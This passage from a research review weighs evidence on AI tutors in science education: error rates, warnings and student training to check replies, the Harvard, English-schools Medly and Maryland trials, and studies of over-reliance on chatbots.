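At an error rate of 1%, students still gain 4.65 points. At 20%, the rate in the Olympiad feedback, they lose two points, and they break even at about 14%. The five-point benefit is invented, and the planted errors were about the topics people were learning, so an ordinary error would probably do less harm. The figures also don't separate out beginners, who might gain more than others from correct replies but would probably also lose more from wrong ones.

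Using an AI tutor without checking its explanations will harm some students on some problems, but those students may still be better off overall than with no tutor. Checking is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the time it takes and the good advice that is wrongly rejected.

### Warnings, doubt and shorter replies

The easiest remedy is to tell students that the AI can make mistakes. Nagashima and colleagues tested this with 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo, who practised algebra with a cartoon fox called Maddox. Some pupils saw a message three times saying that Maddox could make mistakes, while the others saw a message asking them to read carefully. The warned pupils asked for more hints, an average of 1.09 per step compared with 0.75, but they made about as many mistakes as the others and took about as long.

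Surprisingly, pupils asked for more hints after hearing that the hints might be wrong. The researchers think the warning may have made pupils more aware of their own uncertainty. Maddox ran on fixed rules and never made a mistake, so the study couldn't show whether a warning helps pupils catch one. The researchers also did not report what pupils learned, because many missed the final test when classes were cancelled.

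Reminding students in every reply to check the tutor's answers may help slightly. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), 199 database students answered a difficult question alone and then revised their answer with a GPT-4 tutor, which often explained the question badly. On average, their scores fell by 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a full point on a seven-point scale. Scores fell by 0.05 among students randomly assigned a tutor that ended its replies with a reminder to check them, and by 0.14 among the others. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (chance alone would produce one at least this large about 6% of the time), so the evidence is promising but not firm. The researchers suspect that students would stop noticing the reminders after a while.

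*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), by the team behind the statistics chatbot, tested two changes to chatbot replies. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors in logic. Learners did not consult other sources more often, so they probably caught these errors by reading more closely. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer wrong replies, but the effects on their learning were mixed.

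That mixed result isn't surprising, because a tutor that sounds unsure about everything gives students no clue which replies to doubt, and they may reject good explanations along with bad ones. It would be more useful for a tutor to express doubt only when it is likely to be wrong. This would be difficult for questions like the mechanics ones that GPT-5.1 got wrong 100 times out of 100, because asking the model again and comparing its answers would reveal no uncertainty.

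### Teaching students to check

Teaching students to judge a chatbot's replies takes longer than warning them, but it has changed more of what they do. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models work and why they fail, then practised judging replies and improving their questions on topics outside science. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question, but half of these questions left out important information and were likely to produce a poor reply.

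The 76 pupils who had attended the workshop used the poor suggestions 51.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for 40 pupils who hadn't. When workshop pupils used one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other group. They also judged the replies more accurately, and their final answers were modestly better.

The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, and the analysis left out pupils who missed the test session or didn't finish, so the groups may have differed from the start. All the results come from work pupils did with the chatbot two days after the workshop. The poor replies were mostly vague or incomplete. The workshop did not cover checking facts against other sources, so a pupil who has learned to ask for more detail might still believe a detailed but false reply.

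In *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them*, Borse, Bralin and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of preparing first-year university students to assess AI solutions. In a laboratory class, 15 groups of three solved a problem about a sphere rolling down a slope. Another nine groups received an AI solution to that problem and answered 15 questions about it, such as whether the physics suited the situation and whether each step followed from the last. Both tasks took about half an hour. All the groups then assessed an AI solution to a harder problem, about a small sphere rolling inside a spinning bowl. This solution took a broadly sensible approach but skipped the numerical calculation needed to draw the required graph.

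Many of the groups that had solved the first problem gave the AI solution high marks because it looked polished. Several others were sceptical, but because of their own misconceptions. Among the groups that had practised criticising a solution, several noticed that the calculation was missing, and some pointed out a symbol that the solution never properly defined. The researchers describe the comparison as exploratory and don't report how many groups responded in each way. The groups that had practised also had an advantage, because their practice questions followed the same five categories as the final assessment.

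Solving a problem first may help students check an AI's solution more if the AI is solving the same problem rather than a related one. Of the trainee teachers in Uruguay who had made progress with the charged rod, some compared the chatbot's solution with their own and others checked its signs, units and assumptions. The groups in the laboratory class had solved only a related problem, so they had no attempt of their own to compare with the AI's solution. A teacher could combine the two methods by having students attempt a problem and then criticise an AI solution to it, although neither study tested this.

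Li suggests in Stevens News that students perhaps shouldn't use chatbots when they are first learning a concept, but could use them later, when they know the basics and are preparing for a test. This fits the finding that beginners were hurt most, but her study didn't compare early with late use. Such a limit would also be hard to enforce outside the classroom, because students can open a general chatbot whenever they get stuck.

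## What trials in science courses have found

An AI tutor's good explanations help students, but its mistakes harm some of them. A randomised trial can measure whether the help outweighs the harm without counting the mistakes. It does this by comparing how much students with and without the tutor know at the end.

Three randomised trials give the most useful evidence from science courses, but their results conflict. Students at Harvard learned more from an AI tutor than from a good physics class, and pupils in English schools gained from four weeks of revision with an AI tutor. At the University of Maryland, grades were lower in classes that had an AI assistant, although about 85% of the students in those classes never used it.

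### One physics lesson at Harvard

*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from autumn 2023 with 194 students on a large undergraduate physics course. The researchers built their own AI tutor on GPT-4. Its standing instructions were to keep students active, avoid overloading them and reveal one step at a time. They gave it a detailed solution to each problem rather than relying on GPT-4 to solve it. They found that instructions alone couldn't reliably keep the tutor on track in problems with several parts, so the software took students through the parts in order, as the instructor did in class.

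Students in the other group attended an active-learning class, where they worked on the same problems with an instructor's guidance. Such classes usually produce better results than lectures, so the tutor was compared with a strong alternative.

In the first week, one group studied surface tension at home with the tutor while the other studied it in class. The groups swapped in the second week, when the topic was fluid flow. In this crossover design, each student learns both ways, so it matters less if one group has stronger students. Students took a short test before and after each lesson.

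The median score rose from 2.75 before the lessons to 3.5 for students taught in class and 4.5 for students taught by the tutor, gains of 0.75 and 1.75. Kestin and colleagues concluded that students learned "more than twice as much" with the tutor. That is correct for the medians, but the ratio is large partly because the gain in class was small. Harvard (2024) published average scores that were slightly closer together, at 3.6 in class and 4.4 with the tutor. The abstract of the journal version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), omits the ratio and reports that students learned "significantly more".

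After adjusting for students' earlier physics results and several other differences, the researchers put the effect at 0.63 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student taught by the tutor did better than about 74% of those taught in class. The true effect may be larger, because some students scored too close to the top of the test to show everything they had learned. A second method, less sensitive to that problem, gave an estimate of 0.73 to 1.3 SD.

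Students also spent less time with the tutor, a median of 49 minutes. The researchers assumed 60 minutes of learning in class, since tests took up 15 of the 75 minutes. About 30% of students needed more than an hour with the tutor, and those who took longer scored neither better nor worse. The tutor may have worked partly because students could set their own pace. On a five-point scale, students rated their engagement at 4.1 with the tutor and 3.6 in class, though they enjoyed the two about equally.

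The trial's main weakness is that students took the test straight after the lesson. They may have forgotten much of the material by the exam, and the trial can't show whether those taught by the tutor forgot more or less of it. Each student also had only one lesson with the tutor, so some of the extra engagement may have been due to novelty.

The two lessons differed in more than the use of an AI tutor. The AI lesson included videos, and students worked alone at their own pace, which they can't do in a class. A good online lesson without AI might have produced some of the same gain, but no group in the trial took one.

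Some test results are also missing. Each of the 194 students was due to learn once with the tutor and once in class, but the analysis includes only 142 final tests from tutor lessons and 174 from classes. If students who struggled with the tutor were less likely to finish, the average score for tutor lessons would look too high.

The setting was also more controlled than ordinary homework. The Hechinger Report notes that the home sessions were held at set times and supervised over Zoom, so the trial couldn't show whether students would use the tutor unprompted. Kestin was also trying the tutor as a homework assistant, and told the outlet that it seemed to help with basic problems but not advanced ones. Later models are much better at advanced physics, so that limitation may no longer apply.

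### Four weeks of revision in English schools

The most direct evidence about school science comes from a trial of Medly, a commercial platform for pupils preparing for GCSEs, the exams that most pupils in England take at about 16. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, ran the trial with pupils in Years 9 and 10, mostly aged between 13 and 15. Pupils revised a topic that their teachers had already taught them: photosynthesis and respiration in biology, electrolysis in chemistry, or atomic structure in physics.

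Medly gives pupils short lessons and practice questions, marks their written answers against the exam board's criteria, and adjusts the difficulty as they work. The researchers randomly assigned individual pupils to Medly or a control group. Medly pupils got one activity of about 30 minutes each week for four weeks. Control pupils had 30 minutes a week to revise the same topic with anything except Medly. Some used other digital platforms or the BBC's revision site, so the trial mostly compared Medly with ordinary revision rather than with no revision.

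Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 644 took the second. After adjustment for first-test scores, the Medly group averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 and the control group 11.39. The difference of 2.56 marks is an effect size of 0.33 SD (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.48). The effect was positive in all three subjects.

| Subject | Pupils who took the final test | Pupils lost before it | Difference in marks | Effect size in SD (95% interval) |
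|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 312 | 38% | 2.93 | 0.31 (0.11 to 0.51) |
| Chemistry | 217 | 21% | 1.95 | 0.32 (0.06 to 0.58) |
| Biology | 115 | 23% | 2.93 | 0.52 (0.19 to 0.84) |

Medly had its largest effect size in biology. The difference in marks was the same in physics, but the effect size was smaller because pupils' scores there were more spread out. The researchers found no good evidence that the effect differed between subjects. They also found no clear difference in the effect between pupils from poorer families and the rest, although too few poorer pupils took part to rule one out.

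Nearly a third of pupils didn't take the final test (33.2% of the control group and 27.7% of the Medly group). This difference can't explain the result by itself. If the control group had lost pupils at the Medly group's rate, about 26 more of its pupils would have taken the test. They would have needed an average of about 45 marks, on a test with a maximum of 35, to raise the control average to 13.95.

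A more serious possibility is that different kinds of pupils dropped out of the two groups. If the missing Medly pupils would have averaged 10 marks, the missing control pupils would have had to average about 16 to cancel the effect. That seems unlikely, but a smaller difference in the same direction could have made Medly look better than it was. This might happen if pupils struggling with Medly gave up, while confident control pupils skipped a test that wouldn't affect their grades.

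The marking adds some doubt. An AI system marked the answers, then class teachers checked the marks and could change them. The teachers had set up access to Medly, so they could have known which pupils used it. Medly pupils had also spent four weeks writing answers for an AI marker, and may have learned what earns marks from one. Some of that would help in the real exam, because examiners use the same criteria. Harrison and colleagues recommend that future tests use independent markers who don't know which group each pupil was in.

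The trial also recorded how many questions pupils answered on Medly, but not how long control pupils revised. If many control pupils did very little, some of the benefit may have come from giving pupils a definite task each week. Teachers returned a survey about what happened in practice for only six of their 39 trials. They had used Medly during lessons in four of those trials and set it as homework in two.

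Medly paid another organisation to run the evaluation, but the researchers call their result preliminary and don't treat the higher scores of heavy users as proof that more use would help. The trial lasted only four weeks, and Medly may have changed since.

### An assistant that few students used

The University of Maryland wanted to test its own AI assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. The assistant used GPT-4o and retrieved information from materials each instructor chose. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues describe an autumn 2025 trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. The courses included biology and mathematics, but also English and social science. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would get the assistant.

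*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, an October 2026 working paper, reports lower final grades in classes with an AI assistant. The difference was 0.37 standard deviations (SD) among classes taking the same course and 0.29 SD across all the courses. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as 0.29 SD somewhat less than 10% of the time, which doesn't meet the usual 5% standard. The abstract gives only the 0.37 SD figure.

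Students with access to the assistant also did less on the course website. They viewed fewer pages (0.37 SD), were active on fewer days (0.51 SD) and had lower recorded participation (0.90 SD), which includes quizzes, discussion posts and submitted assignments. The drops in page views and active days might just mean that students asked the assistant for information such as the exam date instead of looking it up, but an assistant can't replace participation so easily.

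Only about 15% of students with access used the assistant even once. If they alone accounted for the lower grades, the average loss per user would have been

0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD.

That would move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. The same calculation for participation gives 6 SD, which is absurd. About 40% of the users had only one session, and one conversation with a chatbot seems unlikely to do so much damage.

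Bartanen (2026), a professor of education, argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that readers could reasonably dismiss the findings for this reason, and also objects to calling the system a tutor. By default, the assistant answered questions directly. Instructors could set it to guide students towards an answer instead, but only two had that mode on at the end of term. Most of the use came from one or two science and technology courses, around exam dates.

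Students' requests support Bartanen's objection. About 74% were for information, explanations or solutions, though asking for an explanation can be a good way to learn. Another 11% were for practice or help preparing for tests, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work, the kind of help that was central to the Medly trial.

### What could have lowered the grades

If the users didn't cause the drop, something else must have differed between the two sets of classes. Instructors may have taught differently when an assistant was offered. For example, they might have posted fewer explanations or held fewer discussions because they expected the assistant to answer questions, and that would have affected every student in the class. Users were more likely than students in the same classes who never used the assistant to say that they asked their instructor fewer questions. But users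 had chosen to use it, and they may have differed in other ways.

The offer may also have affected students' use of other AI. Liu and colleagues stress that students had access to many other AI tools. If a university provides an official assistant, students may conclude that AI is acceptable in the course and turn to ChatGPT for their assignments, which the assistant's records wouldn't show.

Chance is another candidate. There were thousands of students but only 30 instructors, and instructors differ in how generously they grade and how many online activities they set. An instructor who gives quizzes on paper, for example, lowers recorded participation for the whole class. To see how much this can matter, suppose that average grades in different instructors' classes vary with an SD of 0.5 (an invented figure). If researchers randomly split 30 instructors into two groups of 15, the gap between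 the groups' average grades would itself vary with an SD of

0.5 × √(1/15 + 1/15) ≈ 0.18.

A gap of at least 0.37 in either direction would then appear about 4% of the time even without an assistant. Comparing classes in the same course removes some of this variation but leaves fewer than 30 instructors to compare.

Students also chose their classes for reasons such as the time of day or what they had heard about the instructor. The resulting differences between classes would even out over many repetitions of the trial, but they might not in one trial of this size.

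Chance and ordinary differences between classes together seem the most likely explanation for the estimated drop in grades, although a change in teaching is also possible. The estimated drop was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university. This would be a serious concern if real, but the researchers found little other evidence that effects differed between groups, and when many groups are compared, one or two are likely to stand out by chance.

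The trial provides even less evidence about whether the assistant helped the people who used it. If it had raised their grades by 0.63 SD, as much as the Harvard tutor raised test scores, the average for the whole class would have risen by 0.63 × 0.15, or about 0.09 SD. A trial with 30 instructors would very probably not have detected a rise that small.

One press report on the trial, *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), states more definitely than the evidence allows that the assistant undermined engagement and hurt students' grades. Another, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026), describes a comparison of users with non-users, but the trial compared classes with and without access. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the study, told Palmer, "We don't have clear findings from the study." The university has not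 yet offered the assistant more widely.

### Smaller trials, and how few there are

There is a lot of research on AI in education, but little of it can show cause and effect. For the AI Hub for Education's review *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), which Stanford University published in November, Walker, Fesler and colleagues had collected 1,686 papers by the end of June 2026. They accepted only 52 as strong evidence of cause, and 42 of those tested tools for students.

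Their count is incomplete. They mostly searched a single preprint site, and none of the three trials above is among the 52. The Medly and Maryland papers came out after June, and the Harvard trial appeared elsewhere. The review covers all subjects, and its category for science outcomes also includes computing.

Walker and colleagues found that AI was more likely to help when students used it to understand material than when they used it to produce work, but neither use helped consistently. Students often liked working with AI even when they learned no more from it. In some studies the gains were still there three days to a week later, but the reviewers found no evidence about whether they last longer.

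A trial by Cao and colleagues (2026) conflicts with the usual advice that a tutor should withhold the answer. In it, 199 American college students got feedback from GPT-5 on tasks about the principles of multimedia design. Students who immediately received the answer and an explanation later scored higher than those who first got encouragement and hints. The subject wasn't science. An earlier trial in school mathematics found the opposite, so the best approach may depend on the quality of the hints and on what students already know.

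Pooling more studies wouldn't necessarily give a clearer answer, because a pooled average can't be more reliable than the studies that go into it. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 papers that combined the results of earlier studies of AI in education. All 39 reached a positive conclusion, and the audit found serious flaws in them that peer review had missed.

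Several of the trials in the Stanford review involve science, though most were small. Taneja and colleagues (2026) had 124 people with a biology major study meiosis, the type of cell division that produces eggs and sperm. One group used a chatbot with text and images, another used a text-only chatbot, and a third searched the textbook. The group with images scored higher than the text-only group, but not significantly higher than the textbook group. People found both chatbots easier and more engaging than searching the textbook, although the text-only group learned the least.

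In a German trial by Henze and colleagues (2026), 50 student teachers analysed physics data with either a chatbot or Excel. They enjoyed the chatbot more but learned about the same amount with either tool. Fütterer and colleagues (2026) gave 241 German pupils a chatbot while they studied physics or English. For some pupils, the researchers added prompts about study strategies or about why the material was useful. Neither group learned significantly more than pupils who used an ordinary chatbot.

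Two other trials had better results. Heldreth and colleagues (2026) found that 58 American high school students learned more neuroscience from an AI platform than from a digital textbook, and were still ahead three to seven days later. Unlike the textbook, the platform also gave students quizzes and feedback, which can improve learning without AI. Kao and colleagues (2025) gave some of 90 Taiwanese pupils ChatGPT's study mode for inquiry activities. Those pupils scored higher on argumentation and critical thinking than pupils who got peer feedback or no help.

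*Development and Preliminary Evaluation of a Teacher-Supervised AI-Assisted Closed-Loop Learning Model* (Xian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the larger trials, in an animal physiology laboratory course at Foshan University in China. The researchers randomly assigned 14 classes (386 students) to a redesigned course or the usual one. After eight weeks, the redesigned classes averaged 94.3 on the final exam and the others averaged 89.1. In a later course, the averages were 85.9 and 84.3, a difference that chance could easily produce.

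The researchers analysed the results by class rather than by student, which makes the comparison more trustworthy than many, but AI was only one part of the new course. An AI system scored students' written answers after each laboratory session and gave them follow-up questions, and teachers reviewed its scores. The redesign also included online preparation and a simulation in which students rehearsed the experiment. Any of these changes, or the extra practice, could have raised the exam scores.

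There is less evidence from chemistry. *Development and Implementation of an AI Tutor To Scaffold Problem-Solving* reports that STEPS, an introductory chemistry tutor, can help students plan solutions, but its developers are still analysing which ways of using it lead to the best learning. *A Preliminary Set of Principles to Support Learning* cites a general chemistry study that added a chatbot to an exercise in which students think alone, discuss with a partner and then share their ideas with the class. The results were promising, but significantly fewer students took part with the chatbot. As at Maryland, an assistant may be of little use if students do less when they have it.

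### Why the results differ

The three main trials differed in nearly every respect that could affect the result.

| | Harvard | English schools | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Active-learning class | Revision with other resources | Same or similar course without the assistant |
| Use of the AI | One supervised lesson, median 49 minutes | Four activities of about 30 minutes | Optional all term; 15% used it |
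| Task | Learning a new topic | Revising a familiar topic | Whatever the student asked |
| Outcome | Test straight after the lesson | Test after four weeks | Final course grade |
| Effect | +0.63 SD | +0.33 SD | −0.37 SD (same course), −0.29 SD (all courses) |

How good a trial's result is depends heavily on what the AI tutor is compared with. In the mathematics trial *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, pupils with a supervised AI tutor did at least as well as pupils with human tutors, which is a better result than it may sound. But differences in the comparison can't explain the pattern in the science trials, because the Harvard tutor was compared with the strongest alternative and still had the largest effect.

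How much students used the AI explains more. The Harvard trial counted results only from students who had worked through a whole lesson with the tutor, and the Medly pupils had an activity to do each week. Most of the Maryland students did not use the assistant. Such low use may be common. A research brief described in Stanford's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* found that many students don't engage with AI tutors, and that human oversight improved engagement but not achievement.

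More time with a tutor isn't always better, though, because it can replace other practice. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, point out that many trials let students decide how long to work. Those trials can't show whether a tool teaches more per minute or changes how long students work. In one school trial in the Stanford review, Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) added an AI tutor to a mathematics platform for 6,997 American pupils. The pupils worked more slowly and answered fewer questions, and overall they learned no more.

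How much of the teaching is left to the student depends on the task. At Harvard, the researchers had chosen the problems, written the solutions and fixed the order of the steps. Medly set the questions and marked the answers. Maryland students started with an empty chat window and had to know what to ask, which is hardest for those who understand least. Contractor and Reyes argue that a trial of a specially designed system provides a lot of evidence about that system but much less about the ordinary chatbots that most students use.

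The size of the effect also depends on the outcome measure. A short test on exactly what students have just studied will usually show a larger gain than a broad exam months later, because less of the exam depends on that one lesson. Similarly, the physiology course found a clear difference in its own exam and hardly any in the next course. A final grade is broader still, and may count homework and participation as well as exams. If the Maryland grades gave credit for online activities, students could have lost marks for skipping them without understanding any less of the subject.

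Finally, it matters who decides whether a student uses the tool. Liu also led a study of Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor that a school district in Arizona offered to 6,000 pupils aged roughly 11 to 14. Teachers chose the problems and decided which pupils should do them. About half of the pupils solved at least two problems a week, far more use than at Maryland, although only 6% spent half an hour a week on it. Barshay reports that pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a state-style year-end test than similar pupils who did less or none. But pupils were not randomly assigned to do more, and keen pupils may have done better anyway. Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, hopes to follow it with a randomised trial.

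## Over-reliance and what students can do alone

The tools tested at Harvard and in English schools left most of the thinking to the student. A student working alone with a general chatbot can skip that thinking, and may finish the homework quickly and get a good mark but be unable to solve a similar problem without help.

### What counts as over-reliance

Students over-rely on AI when they use it in place of the thinking that produces learning, or when they accept its output without the checking it needs, for example by believing a wrong explanation. Students can over-rely on AI even if it never makes a mistake.

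Frequent use of a chatbot isn't the same as over-reliance. A student who has one quiz them every evening still does the remembering. Another might use one only once, to write the analysis for the term's only laboratory report, and miss the course's only practice at writing an analysis.

Over-reliance differs from cheating, which means breaking a rule. If a teacher allows AI, students can let it do so much of an assignment that they learn nothing, without breaking any rule. A student who understands an experiment but secretly has a chatbot polish the report's English may be cheating, but loses no practice in physics.

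Over-reliance differs from sensible delegation. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) contrasts cognitive offloading with cognitive surrender. Offloading means handing over a narrow task while staying in charge of the reasoning, as when a student multiplies with a calculator but decides what to multiply and whether the result makes sense. A student who surrenders adopts the AI's answer as their own with hardly any scrutiny.

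Suppose a student measures how a beaker of hot water cools. At first the water is 60 °C warmer than the room, and after 5, 10 and 15 minutes the difference is 50.8, 43.0 and 36.4 °C. The student reasons that water loses heat more slowly as it gets closer to room temperature, and so chooses the model

difference = A × e^(−t/τ),

where t is the time, A is the difference at the start and τ sets how fast it shrinks. The student then asks an AI to find the values of A and τ that fit best, and gets 60 °C and 30 minutes. This is delegation. The AI has done the arithmetic, and the student can plot the curve to check it against the readings.

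Now suppose the student pastes in the four readings and asks which equation to use. The AI might suggest a straight line, which passes within 0.7 °C of every reading. But the line predicts that the water will reach room temperature after about 38 minutes and then get colder than the room, while the exponential model predicts that it will still be about 17 °C warmer than the room at that time. Even if the AI suggests the exponential, this is over-reliance in a physics course because the student has skipped the physics, which was to work out how the rate of cooling depends on temperature.

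The judgment could be different in another course. If a data analysis course teaches curve fitting, having the AI fit the curves replaces the practice. A student who has already chosen a model could learn a lot by asking the AI for alternative models and testing them. Applying the definition requires knowing what the exercise was for and what the student was thinking. Researchers seldom know both, so they measure time spent, requests for answers and unassisted performance instead.

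### How relying on AI could weaken learning

The usual explanation has several parts. A student who can get the answer at once makes less effort and retrieves less from memory, and retrieving something is one of the best ways to remember it. They get used to quick answers and give up sooner when they have to work alone. Because the homework went well, they also think they know the material and see no reason to study it again.

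Effort is the easiest step to measure, at least in terms of time spent. Rismanchian and colleagues found that students came to spend less time on mathematics problems that a chatbot could easily solve. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) found that Chinese pupils finished homework faster after they started using AI. But in a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students with AI spent just as long on the task. They spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information.

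Psychologists have shown that practice tests, which make people retrieve information from memory, help them remember more than passive study does, but this evidence mostly predates chatbots. Trials of AI have measured what students remember afterwards, but not how often they retrieved information while working. In a trial by Barcaui (2025), business undergraduates in Brazil studied a topic with or without unrestricted ChatGPT. *The word permanent isn't in the paper* (2026), a blog post about the trial, reports that the ChatGPT group remembered 11 percentage points less about six weeks later (0.68 SD). This could be because they retrieved less information while studying or because they studied less.

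The evidence is mixed on whether students can judge how AI affects their learning. Pupils in a Turkish trial didn't notice that ChatGPT had reduced their learning. But in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had used AI estimated its effect on their test scores fairly accurately, while those who hadn't used it overestimated how much it would have helped them.

This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies measured every step in the same students. A student could also remember less because they practised less, without becoming less persistent or more overconfident.

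### Ten minutes of AI help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026; a different Liu led the Maryland trial) provides the best evidence on persistence. It reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Two experiments used fraction tasks and one used reading comprehension, so none tested science.

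In the first experiment, people worked on 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, and the control group had no AI. The researchers had already given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

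The other two experiments used the same design, and each of the three sessions lasted about 15 minutes or less. The table shows the results for the three final questions, when the AI was no longer available.

| Task | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
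| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The AI group solved significantly fewer questions in every experiment. It also skipped more questions, though in the second experiment the difference could easily be due to chance.

The first experiment exaggerated the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that test without knowing any fractions. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the remaining control group was stronger. For the second experiment, they selected people by an unassisted test at the start. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples that later disappeared, in case losing a sidebar was itself disruptive. With these changes, the gap in problems solved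 shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (0.20 SD), which is the better estimate for fractions.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group. People who said they hadn't used the AI did best, solving 89%. The groups had done about equally well on the opening test, but people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task.

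Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of low persistence, distinct from ability, but the two are hard to tell apart because people are more likely to skip a problem they can't do. Participants who had asked for answers had also practised fractions less, so missed practice could explain the lower scores and some of the skipping without any general loss of persistence.

The participants were also paid the same whatever they did, whereas students usually have grades to consider. They answered the final questions straight away, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. The experiments show that getting answers from AI for a few minutes can leave people worse at the same kind of task immediately afterwards, but they don't show that months of AI use make students give up more easily.

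### A chatbot that gave answers and one that gave hints

An earlier trial in Turkish schools tested what happens when pupils practise with AI and then take a test without it. Bastani and colleagues ran it in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11, and published the final paper in 2025. The Hechinger Report describes the procedure, based on a 2024 draft. Teachers reviewed a mathematics topic they had already taught. Some classes then practised it with ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints, and some without AI, before all pupils took a test alone. Each class did this for four topics, in 90-minute sessions.

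Pupils with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17% lower on the test. Pupils with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems than pupils without AI, and scored about the same on the test.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, from the business school where Bastani works, correctly reports that the hint-giving version reduced the harm. But that version produced no measurable gain in learning, even though pupils solved more than twice as many practice problems with it. A teacher looking only at the practice scores would have thought it a great success. Pupils who used it also thought they had done significantly better on the test than they had.

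The trial can't show that hints alone made the difference between the two chatbots, because the researchers also gave the hint-giving version the correct solutions. Ordinary ChatGPT solved only half of the problems correctly, and its method was wrong 42% of the time, so pupils who used it may have done badly on the test partly because they learned wrong methods from it. But many asked it for the answer, which fits the researchers' view that they were using it as a crutch.

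Liu and colleagues' experiments help to separate these explanations. Their AI always had the correct solution, and people who had used it still did worse alone. So an AI tutor can reduce what people can do without it even if it makes no mistakes. A current chatbot would make far fewer errors in school mathematics than the one in the Turkish trial, but that wouldn't protect a pupil who only copies its answers.

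### Evidence from science

In an early experiment, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) asked 91 university students to use either ChatGPT or Google to research nanoparticles in sunscreen and recommend what to do about them. The students who used ChatGPT reported less mental effort but justified their recommendations less well. The experiment used GPT-3.5, now long outdated, and assessed a single piece of work rather than what students could do later. It still shows clearly that a task can become easier while the reasoning becomes weaker. Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025) point to the same risk in *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, a review of 70 studies of language models in education. If a model finds and organises the information, students may not stop to think about it.

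There has been little follow-up in science courses. In *Help or Hype?* (2025), 49 physics students could choose whether to use AI. From one problem to the next, scores rose by an average of 0.43 points among the 39 who used it and fell by an average of 1.8 points among the ten who did not. This is the opposite of what we would expect from over-reliance, but the students chose their own group, the group without AI was very small, and the difference wasn't statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.06).

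Contractor and Reyes ran a much stronger experiment, which randomly assigned 211 undergraduates at an American college to work with or without AI on an unfamiliar topic. The topics were CRISPR gene editing, carbon capture and blockchain, so only part of the experiment was about science. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about their topic and write an essay of about 500 words. The AI group could use any tool, including a GPT-4o account that was already open. Everyone then took a short test without AI.

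The control group averaged 56.3% on the test and the AI group scored 6.7 percentage points higher, an effect of 0.27 SD. A week later, on another test without AI, the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead. When the students wrote a second essay alone, the AI group's essays were clearer and more relevant to the question. Some students, more of them in the AI group, broke the rules on the first test, but the researchers estimate that this explains only a modest part of the gain.

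The researchers also read the ChatGPT conversations. About half of the students who used AI worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and they still had their gains in test scores a week later. About a third had it do the work for them. Their first essays were better, but the improvement was gone by the second. The students chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between the randomly assigned groups.

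These results don't necessarily contradict those of Liu and colleagues. Contractor and Reyes's students were learning something new, where an explanation helps, and they earned more if they did well. Liu and colleagues' participants were practising a skill most of them already had, where the benefit comes from doing the problems, and they gained nothing by getting them right. A student reading about CRISPR for the first time is more like Contractor and Reyes's students, while one working through a set of mechanics problems is more like Liu and colleagues' participants.

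### Guidance on how to use AI

If what students ask for matters so much, teaching them to ask for better things might help. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) tested this at a Chilean university in a course on econometrics, the statistics that economists use. All students could use a version of ChatGPT that Gallegos had set up with ten semesters of course materials.

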